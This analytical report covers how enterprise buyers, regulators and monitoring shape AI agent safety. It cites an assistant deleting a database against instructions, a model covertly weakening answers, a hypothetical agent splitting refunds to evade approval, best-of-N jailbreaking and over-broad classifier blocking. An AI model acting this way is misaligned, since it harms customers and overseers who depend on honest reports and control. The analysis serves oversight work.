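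That calculation also assumes that later cases will resemble the ones in the pilot. Fraudsters will try to make them different, and the developer may replace the model. Even the same model could behave differently after the pilot. Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales document from the time of its Claude 3.5 models, described to business customers research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase triggers hidden instructions. An ordinary pilot would almost certainly miss such a model.

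Customers can make pilots more informative. *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (Sweeney, 2026) recommends agreeing on a baseline and written measures of success before launch, because small flaws can otherwise go unnoticed in a controlled pilot and multiply later. The bank, for example, could have its own fraud team write fake disputes and use the share that the agent refuses to pay as one measure.

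At least one customer appears to have looked beyond accuracy when comparing models. In Anthropic's sales document, a product manager at the software company GitLab says that Claude stood out in the company's evaluation for its ability to reduce "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". Anthropic picked the quotation, so it is poor evidence of what customers generally do.

### Legal review and approval

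The bank's lawyers try to turn the developer's answers into contractual promises. The developer sends its standard contract and data terms, and the lawyers ask where it may store the bank's data, which subcontractors will see it and how much notice the bank will get before a model changes. If the developer told the security team that it always warns customers about changes but won't promise thirty days' notice in writing, it probably overstated what it does. Legal review otherwise tells the bank little new about the agent, and liability terms mostly settle who pays if something goes wrong.

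A committee usually makes the final decision. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, has told sellers of security products that persuading a customer's head of security is no longer enough. Other executives share responsibility for AI risks and have a say in the purchase, according to *Cross-Functional AI Risks Are Driving Security Purchase Decisions Well Beyond the CISO* (Heyman, 2026).

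The committee works mostly from evidence that other people have gathered, but it can catch contradictions in that evidence. For example, the security team may have accepted the agent because staff would approve each refund, while the finance team expects to save money by not having those staff. The committee might then approve the purchase but limit each refund to $50. The limit would protect the bank without requiring the developer to improve anything.

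### How often buyers ask about behaviour

Customers have become stricter about AI, but surveys show little sign that they choose suppliers by how safely their models behave. In April 2025 the software-review site G2 surveyed 1,169 business decision-makers, CFO Dive reported. Most of their companies had set stricter requirements for AI software than for other technology, but nearly half of the enterprise buyers had switched suppliers to get better AI features. More than two-thirds of respondents said they would pay extra for AI capabilities if the supplier could show value or productivity gains. In HG Insights' surveys, transparent pricing has topped buyers' wish lists every year since 2023.

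G2 and HG Insights both earn money from software companies that want to know how to sell more, so their surveys may cover features and price more than safety. But independent advice to buyers can have a similar emphasis. Sweeney's list of things to settle before signing includes price caps, exit terms and the supplier's plans for replacing its leaders. For AI agents, Sweeney advises customers to keep control of permissions, oversight and audit trails.

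The most direct figure concerns red-team reports, which describe the results of deliberate attacks on a model. 张 writes that 8% of companies' tenders for AI required such a report in the latest quarter, up from 1.6% a year earlier. 张 took the figure from a July 2026 podcast, which attributed it to a quick Gartner survey, and gives neither the sample nor the wording of the question, so it should not carry much weight. In *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone*, a research note from the same month, the Gartner analysts Schmidt and Xu (2026) predicted that suppliers with strong automated red-teaming would earn customers' trust. The note's public summary gives no figure for how many customers ask about red-teaming.

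Tenders could also understate customers' interest, because a customer can test behaviour without asking for a report. An employee of a Chinese AI developer told 张 that customers' pilots now test whether a model can do real tasks in a stable and controllable way. The employee said that safety concerns often lead customers to delay signing, ask for another evaluation or choose a rival. This is one person's impression, but it fits the idea that behaviour matters most during the pilot.

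### How much of the demand comes from the law

Many of the bank's questions come from its own regulators. Starting in 2011, US regulators expected banks to test and monitor the models behind decisions such as lending, including models they bought. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks and their suppliers relied heavily on this guidance. Three federal agencies replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance still covers suppliers' products, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the agencies. The guidance is also unenforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for ignoring it.

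This guidance therefore gives the bank no rules for its refund agent. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, in American Banker, concludes that bankers themselves will have to sort out many of the concerns about AI. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, argues that the agencies left out generative AI because it is changing too fast for fixed rules, not necessarily because banks don't need controls. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, so stricter expectations may return.

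Since January 2025, an EU regulation on technology risk has required banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to include certain terms in the contracts, including rights to inspect the most important suppliers. In the United States, a hospital that wants a developer to process patient records must first sign an agreement in which the developer promises to protect the records and report breaches. These laws create strong demand for data protection, but the patient-privacy rules don't make a model's medical advice more accurate.

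The EU's AI Act will have more influence on behaviour. If the bank also wanted AI to score people's loan applications, the Act would class that system as high-risk. The seller would have to show that the system was accurate and robust, and the bank would have to monitor it and assign people to oversee it. The seller would also need information from the developer of the underlying model, so some of the pressure would reach that developer too. The bank's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

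The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank that signs a three-year contract at the end of 2026 still has reason to ask about compliance before signing, because the contract will outlast both dates, though the question is less urgent if the bank can easily switch suppliers.

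No survey separates customers' own worries from those of their regulators, so it is hard to say how much pressure on suppliers would remain without the law. Much of the demand for data security probably would, because a bank can lose customers after a leak even if no regulator fines it. No general law requires software suppliers to have SOC 2 reports, yet Vanta, which sells software for obtaining them, had about $220 million in annual recurring revenue by 2025, according to Sacra. KPMG, which sells SOC audits, says that some organisations use the reports to decide whether to start or continue working with a supplier.

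Without the law, demand for fairness would probably shrink more. When a scoring system wrongly rejects a good applicant, the bank loses the profit on one loan and may never find out, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. The bank therefore has little commercial reason to pay for finding such errors. Askell and colleagues give a similar example, in which an authority buys biased software for deciding which defendants to release. The law therefore increases demand most when the buyer itself would lose little from the system's errors.

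Laws can also influence companies they don't bind. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), the Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick suggests that businesses add requirements US states are beginning to adopt, such as independent assessments, to their own supplier checks. They could then get better evidence without waiting for national regulation, but they would still depend on legislators to work out what a good assessment involves.

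### Procurement and audits as governance

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that checks like these can steer AI development. They say that customers, auditors, insurers and investors all need to know how risky an AI system is. If developers disclosed this in a standard form, they reason, the safer ones would win more contracts and raise money on better terms, and competitors would copy them. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society. They use "due diligence" to mean investors examining a company before putting money into it, which differs from the bank's checks.

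They express the value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Risk-adjusted value (RAV) is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average return, σ(X) (sigma) is how much the return typically varies, and λ (lambda) is how strongly the buyer dislikes that variation. Suppose two AI systems would each earn a bank $10 million a year on average, but the returns typically vary by $2 million with one and $6 million with the other. If λ is 0.5, the systems are worth $9 million and $7 million a year to the bank, so it would pay up to $2 million a year more for the predictable one.

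Poor information can distort λ in either direction. A bank enthusiastic about AI might behave as if λ were 0.3 and pay only $1.2 million extra for predictability. A bank nervous about an unfamiliar technology might behave as if λ were 0.8 and pay $3.2 million extra. If so, better disclosure would make the enthusiastic bank more demanding, but it could make the nervous bank less demanding.

The formula also assumes that the bank knows how much each system's results vary, but after a pilot of 1,000 cases it has only a rough idea. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out externalities unless someone adds them, and better disclosure alone would not change that.

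Tomei and colleagues' best examples of procurement involve governments. The US military, with a budget of $916 billion, can make suppliers meet detailed standards for safety and performance, and NASA did the same in the Apollo programme. They also mention Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules affect working conditions and product quality at their suppliers. These buyers can dictate terms because they are so important to their suppliers. A single bank usually can't dictate terms to a leading AI developer, although many banks with the same requirements might.

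One example of a successful audit comes from Zoom, the video-calling company. When its security came under scrutiny during the pandemic, Zoom hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine it, then improved its encryption. This supports the claim that outside checks can change a product. But security firms have established ways to find flaws in encryption, whereas auditors have much less experience judging whether an AI agent will behave well in untested situations.

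The disclosures that Tomei and colleagues propose would give customers some of what standard checks lack. Developers would report the scale, frequency and results of their adversarial tests, and how much computing power they use for safety each quarter. Tomei and colleagues worry about "safety washing", in which companies look safe on paper without becoming safer, as some investment funds have done with environmental standards. The complaints about SOC 2 reports suggest that this danger is serious, since those reports cover controls that are easier to check than a model's behaviour. Tomei and colleagues also recognise that disclosure can be too expensive for start-ups, citing research in which tripling a start-up's compliance costs could turn a 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. Strict checks could therefore leave customers with fewer suppliers.

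Anthropic has begun to let outsiders examine it more deeply. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators almost the same access as employees and the freedom to publish their conclusions. 张 reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, now have such access at Anthropic. Small firms could learn more from the evaluators' published findings than from any questionnaire they could afford to send. But 张 points out that this depends on whether the evaluators look at the right risks, whether the developer fixes what they find, and whether customers get enough detail to decide if a system suits them. Amodei may also have made the proposal more out of his own convictions than because customers demanded it.

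## Predictable behaviour and the monitoring of agents at work

Once the bank has signed, it needs its refund agent to keep behaving as it did in the pilot. Buyers usually call this predictability, which covers several demands. The service should be running when the bank's customers need it (its "uptime"). The agent should settle identical disputes the same way each time. The developer should give notice before it changes or withdraws the model. The agent should stay within its permissions, so that one with a $50 limit never refunds $500.

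Uptime is the most familiar demand, and software suppliers often compensate customers when uptime falls below a target. Uptime has little to do with safety, because a dangerous system can be available all day. Consistency, stable versions and staying within permissions have much more to do with how a model behaves, and they matter more once businesses let agents take actions.

### Small error rates and long tasks

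A person can decide not to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent acts on its own mistakes. To settle a disputed charge, a bank's agent might work through 50 steps, such as finding the transaction, reading the shop's records and checking the refund policy. If every step has to go right, and each does so with probability p independently of the others, the agent completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

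| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

In 1,000 disputes of 50 steps each, the agent would fail about 395 times if it got each step right 99% of the time, and about 49 times at 99.9%. Few chatbot users would notice the difference between one wrong answer in a hundred and one in a thousand, but for a business buying an agent, the same improvement could determine whether the agent saves any money. A developer that sells agents therefore has a strong commercial reason to work on rare errors.

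Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. Their mistakes tend to cluster, so they handle more disputes without any error than the formula predicts. An agent that misreads the refund policy, for example, may get ten steps wrong in one dispute and none in the next. Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9% per step.

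But some mistakes are hard to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The formula counts this as one failure, the same as an unfinished refund. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a research review, most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. The review therefore recommends also testing agents for recoverability and governability, roughly whether people can repair the damage and keep the agent under control.

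### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Most tests of agents report accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single run. Two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. Suppose both complete 60% of a bank's disputes. One always succeeds on the same 60 out of 100, so the bank can give it those and send the rest to staff. The other has a 60% chance of succeeding on any given dispute, so the bank can't predict which attempts will fail.

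Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measure this difference by running each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². The agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task at which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one at which it succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. The first agent in the example therefore has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04.

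Consistency is one of four parts of reliability in their scheme, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and which uses twelve measures in all. Robustness is how well an agent copes with small changes, such as a reworded instruction or a failed connection. They define predictability more narrowly than most buyers do, as whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. For example, an agent that claims to be 80% sure should succeed about 80% of the time. Safety is how rarely the agent breaks the rules of its task and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

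The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and changes to bookings. The group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the rest. Every agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and introduced technical faults. After an agent finished a task, they asked it how confident it was, and they used another language model to look for broken rules.

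Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Every model had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction.

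Stated confidence became more accurate, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the error the bank fears.

Rabanser and colleagues think this uneven progress suggests that developers deliberately trained their models to be safer and to judge their own confidence better. That would fit with customers' demands shaping models, but the researchers did not examine why developers made these choices. They also found that the three developers' best models were about equally reliable. A bank looking for a much more reliable supplier would not have found one, so its purchase could do little to reward one developer for greater reliability.

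The results depend on two sets of tasks, and the group ran each with only one version of the software that connects a model to its tools. Developers have since released stronger models, so today's agents may be more reliable than the ones tested. The overall reliability score deliberately leaves out safety, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that commits a trivial violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a severe violation in 1% both get a safety score of 0.99, but most banks would much prefer the first.

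### Fixed versions and retirement notices

Developers have partly met the demand for stability. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model name a customer can request will always refer to the same model. It never updates a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) under an existing name. It releases an improved version under a new name, and the customer decides when to switch. The bank can therefore be fairly sure that the model it tested in March is the one answering its customers in September.

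The promise still allows Anthropic to change parts of the system around the model, including the software that routes requests, the classifiers that screen them for dangerous content, and the method for choosing each word of the answer. Anthropic warns that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

Customers have also lost a setting for reducing variation. "Temperature" controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and many businesses set it to zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface through which customers' software calls its models, and advises customers to guide the model with written instructions instead. The loss may not matter much, since the Princeton group set temperature to zero wherever it could and still found low consistency.

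A fixed version is useful only while the developer keeps it running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older models that many customers had built into products. One user complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

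Anthropic now promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a model, down from six months in an earlier version of its *Model Deprecations*. Claude Opus 3 got about six months' notice in 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5, whose retirement Anthropic announced in November 2026, got exactly 60 days. Anthropic partly makes up for the shorter notice by publishing an earliest possible retirement date for each model, usually a year after its release.

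Anthropic sells mostly to businesses but still shortened the notice it gives before retiring models, which weakens the claim that business demand produces stability. It says it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Many of the same customers want the newest models, and so far that demand seems to have been stronger than the demand for stability.

Stable versions keep test results valid, which helps outside evaluators as well as the bank, but they also keep old flaws in use. If newer models break fewer rules, as the Princeton results suggest, a bank that stays on a two-year-old model because it knows its quirks may be choosing predictability over safety.

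### Permissions, human approval and activity logs

The bank can also control what the agent can do. It could give the agent its own account, with access to card transactions but not to mortgages or staff records. Security specialists call this "least privilege", meaning that each account gets only the access its job requires. Refunds of up to $50 would go through automatically, and larger ones would wait for an employee's approval. The bank would log every action, send an alert if refunds suddenly tripled, and keep a way to cut off the agent's access at once.

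Such controls may come from the developer, from another supplier or from the bank's own engineers. The software that controls which agents exist and what each can access is called a control plane. In August 2026 the news site VentureBeat asked 169 companies what arrangement they expected to have for theirs by the end of the year. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that 26% expected an AI provider to run it and 33% expected a mixture of the provider's tools and outside ones.

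*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes another VentureBeat survey, which found that the typical company uses three such coordinating platforms at once, partly because it does not fully trust any supplier's security. Other suppliers are taking advantage of this, including the identity-management company Okta, which in April 2026 released a function that Forkast describes as a kill switch for AI agents.

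The most detailed figures on how many customers use these controls come from Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In 53% of their organisations, agents handle low-risk tasks alone but need human review for riskier ones. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% let agents work entirely on their own, according to The Paypers. About 68% review agents' permissions.

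Enforcement is weaker. When an agent goes beyond its assigned role, 38% of the organisations require human approval and 24% require a record of the action, but only 11% block it automatically. Monitoring is mostly periodic at 59%, so an agent could misbehave for some time before anyone looked. In the past year, 82% discovered agents they had not known about and so could not have been supervising properly.

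Least privilege also seems to be rarer than customers think. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 33% of 202 large organisations surveyed limited their agents to the access they needed. Yet 94% were confident in their controls. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence, which ran the survey with a research firm, suggests that this confidence mostly reflects having a written policy (SecureWorld, *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*).

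Security companies helped pay for both surveys and benefit from alarming results. But Deloitte found much the same in its own survey, where about 80% of organisations lacked mature controls for agents, such as clear limits on their decisions and real-time monitoring. In Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half of the 3,600 decision-makers surveyed report having AI that can act independently, and 87% see a gap in how they approve and control it.

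Many customers respond to these worries by giving agents less to do. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not act. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) also reports that 1,100 developers and technology professionals use agents much more than a year ago, but 82% worry about accuracy and security, and most of their organisations limit what agents may do alone.

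Some companies may be becoming more cautious. In August 2026, 56% of companies with autonomous agents let them change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% in July, according to Plumb (2026) in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. That is a suspiciously large fall for one month, and a change in who answered probably explains some of it.

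This caution may put more pressure on developers than any security questionnaire. An agent that only looks things up does much less paid work than one that handles whole disputes, so an unreliable agent earns its developer less even when no customer switches supplier. But the bank's own controls weaken this pressure because, like the extra training that Tsoy's buyers add, they make up for what the developer leaves undone.

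### Reliable agents can still do harm

An agent that writes a convincing scam email every time a criminal asks for one is consistent. It would also score well on robustness if it complied however the criminal phrased the request. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate about its own confidence while pursuing goals its user never intended.

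A safeguard that protects the public can also make a product less predictable for the customer. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had restricted an earlier model of the same class because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was the first in that class it sold to everyone. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could also give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

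Anthropic therefore put automated classifiers in front of the model to check each request and any files, search results and saved notes the model reads. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request about hacking, biology or chemistry normally goes to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Customers can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

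Businesses that build Claude into their own products have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, when the model refuses a request, their software receives a code that normally means success and a note of why the model stopped. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the refusal as an answer.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that under 5% of sessions have a fallback. That average is not much use to an individual customer. Anthropic chose to block nearly all biology questions at launch, so a drug company would see fallbacks constantly, while an insurer might almost never see one.

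The classifiers are also more likely to raise a false alarm during long tasks. If they wrongly flagged one request in 1,000, a session of 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of being interrupted. Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, described the safeguards as a control that customers depend on but do not operate.

### The complaints and what Anthropic changed

The angriest complaints were about a different restriction. When Fable 5 detected certain requests about building advanced AI models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic and mentioned it in a 319-page document on the model's safety (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

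For a business, hidden limits are much worse than visible ones. A customer who knows that a request failed can try another model, but one who gets a poor answer without explanation may rely on it. The restriction also gave every customer a reason to wonder whether any bad answer was deliberate. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage".

Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the limits visible, but it kept the restriction. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

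The visible safeguards also caused trouble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to the weaker model. Buyers therefore had less outside evidence about a model whose behaviour they already found hard to predict. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

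In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model in the company's tests, mostly because Fable 5 could now answer everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to the weaker model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

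The August update shows that a promise of fixed versions does not guarantee stable behaviour. Customers who had chosen Fable 5 kept the same model, yet a hospital asking it about lab results would have seen its behaviour change considerably. This change was welcome, but a stricter classifier could be introduced in the same way.

It is unclear whether the complaints improved Fable 5 or made it less safe. Customers who are interrupted by fewer false alarms have less reason to look for ways around a safeguard. Forrester predicted at launch that the first document most corporate security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts that got past the fallbacks. Anthropic says that the new biology classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many get through.

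Customers are unlikely to supply that figure. A student whose homework question is blocked will complain, but no customer loses money when the classifier lets a would-be bioterrorist through. Developers can therefore learn a great deal about false alarms from complaints, but almost nothing about missed threats. Anthropic expected its strict safeguards to frustrate users and launched with them anyway. Customer demand can't easily explain that decision, though it better explains the later improvements.

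More precise safeguards could still serve both customers and the public. Anthropic has started a verification programme that gives approved life scientists access to several of its models with looser limits on biology. Drug companies have a commercial reason to help build such a system, because it would let them do work that the ordinary safeguards block.

### Which controls help against misaligned agents

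A misaligned agent pursues goals that its developer and customer did not intend. Controls that a business buys to prevent ordinary mistakes sometimes also work against such an agent, depending on whether the controls rely on its cooperation.

Permission limits probably help the most. An agent that cannot reach the mortgage system cannot damage it, whether the agent is confused, under a hacker's influence or deliberately disobedient. A spending limit similarly restricts an agent that quietly diverts computing power to its own purposes. But Plumb reports that 21% of companies cannot stop an agent's runaway spending in real time. Some agents also need broad access to be useful, and a coding agent that can repair a company's software can usually damage it as well.

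Human approval works well against honest mistakes, because a confused agent usually doesn't hide what it is doing. But a misaligned agent might describe a bad refund as a routine correction, or avoid review by splitting a $2,500 payment into fifty refunds of $50. The bank could guard against this with a daily limit and staff who check the original records instead of the agent's summary. It would have some reason to pay for both, since human fraudsters use the same tricks.

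The bank can find the fifty refunds in its activity logs afterwards, if the agent cannot edit the logs and someone reads them. Real-time alerts are better, because an agent can do a great deal between monthly reviews. The bank may also keep what it finds to itself, since reporting a misaligned agent could be embarrassing.

Consistency makes bad behaviour easier to reproduce and study, but it does not show that a model is safe, because a sleeper agent could still get a perfect score in tests. Fixed versions help evaluators by giving them time to examine a model before the developer replaces it. Uptime guarantees and retirement notices protect only the buyer's business. The Fable 5 classifiers, by contrast, mainly protect the public from malicious users. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that they apply to all traffic, whatever a customer has agreed about storing its data.

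The bank's controls apply only to agents inside the bank. They would not have affected the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Developers could use the same permission systems and alerts on the agents they run themselves, and selling such tools to customers may make them cheaper to build. But the bank has little commercial reason to insist that developers use them this way.

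## Data protection against misuse monitoring

To settle a disputed charge, the bank's refund agent sends the developer a list of card purchases and whatever the customer has written about them. The bank would like the developer to delete this data once the agent has its answer. The developer may want to keep it for a few weeks, because it checks the traffic to its models for signs of harmful use (misuse monitoring), and some signs appear only when it compares many requests. These two aims came into open conflict in the summer of 2026, and the customers got most of what they wanted.

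### The protections on sale

Businesses worry that a model will learn their secrets and repeat them to a competitor. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company has never trained on business data without explicit permission. A developer can store customer data to monitor for misuse without training on it.

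Other promises limit how long the developer stores data. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if the law requires it or someone's safety depends on it. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI has to approve them first, and they must make sure their own users follow its rules.

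Zero retention has gaps. Features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files, still store data. OpenAI also scans images for child sexual abuse and keeps any flagged images for human review, because US law requires it to report such material. The promise covers only storage and human readers. Automated systems still read every prompt, as the consulting firm Convective stresses in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

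Where a supplier does store data, the customer may be able to hold the encryption key. Microsoft, for example, lets businesses that use OpenAI's models through its cloud encrypt stored data with their own keys. A thief who copies the files cannot read them, and the customer can lock everyone out by withdrawing the key. But software has to decrypt data before analysing it, so the key doesn't limit what a program can read once the customer has authorised it.

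Customers pay for some of this protection. OpenAI charges 10% more for its newer models when a customer wants its data kept in a chosen region. This surcharge is better evidence of willingness to pay than most surveys offer, although it only shows that customers will pay for privacy.

### Why monitoring needs stored data

A developer can still check for misuse under zero retention. A classifier reads each request as it arrives, blocks it if it looks dangerous, and then discards it. This works against someone who asks outright for help breaking into a hospital's computers, but much less well if they split the job across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from OpenAI in which each request looks like ordinary research and only the whole series suggests a cyberattack.

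Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are five times as likely as other users to ask each of six innocent-looking questions. After one of these questions, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only about 1 in 2,000, which is far too low to justify blocking them. After all six, it is about 61%, if the questions are otherwise independent. A developer that deletes each question as soon as it has answered it can't combine this evidence, so its estimate never rises above about 1 in 2,000.

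Other attacks rely on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version had a 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. A developer could probably catch the crudest attempts without storing any text, by counting blocked requests from each account. Counting doesn't help when the classifier flags none of the individual requests, as may happen in an espionage or extortion campaign.

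Such campaigns can also be spread over time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Anthropic also worries about thieves who use a business customer's own login. If the customer is a respectable bank, the thieves' requests appear to come from the bank, so the developer may notice the theft only by comparing the requests with the bank's normal activity. A similar comparison can reveal an agent that slowly drifts from its task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

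Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. If so, a developer that wants to catch these attacks has to decide how much to retain and who should hold it.

### From the June rule to the November beta

Anthropic's first solution was to store the records itself. From June 9, the day it released Fable 5, it required every prompt and response to be stored for 30 days, both for that model and for Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved partners can use. The rule applied even to businesses with zero-retention agreements, including those that used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These businesses could keep zero retention only on older Claude models.

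Anthropic tried to limit the intrusion. By default, its staff could not read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required otherwise.

Many regulated companies still found the rule hard to accept. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This claim is probably too sweeping, since the regulation allows suppliers to store personal data under certain conditions.

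Customers gave Anthropic more practical reasons. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Some material, such as lawyers' confidential advice or drug safety reports, comes with strict rules about who may see it, and those rules exclude reviewers at an AI company.

On August 19 OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some recent launches had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. Axios drew the contrast with Anthropic in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

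A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required records in their own cloud storage (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic confirmed this on September 1, when it launched Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers and held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks helped decide who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data.

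Anthropic could hardly have done all of that in the 13 days after OpenAI's preview. It was probably already changing course because of its own customers, though OpenAI's announcement may have sped this up.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers full zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for their own internal business applications. It later added Fable 5.2. Some companies that build products on Claude could also extend the offer to their eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic kept the right to change or withdraw the arrangement, for instance if someone misused it.

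By late November, both systems were at least partly available to eligible customers. OpenAI began a phased release of Private Safety Processing on September 22, according to Convective. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on November 24 that Anthropic's system had reached its first customers, and Pogorelec described it a day later as a public beta. It was available to customers who bought Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, but not yet to those using Microsoft's service. Everyone else who used the Fable models still had to accept 30 days of data storage by default.

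### How the two designs work

Suppose the bank uses Fable 5.2 with all of Anthropic's new options turned on. Each request goes through four steps:

1. Classifiers check the request as it arrives, as they did before, and the model answers.
2. The prompt and response go into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's key. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
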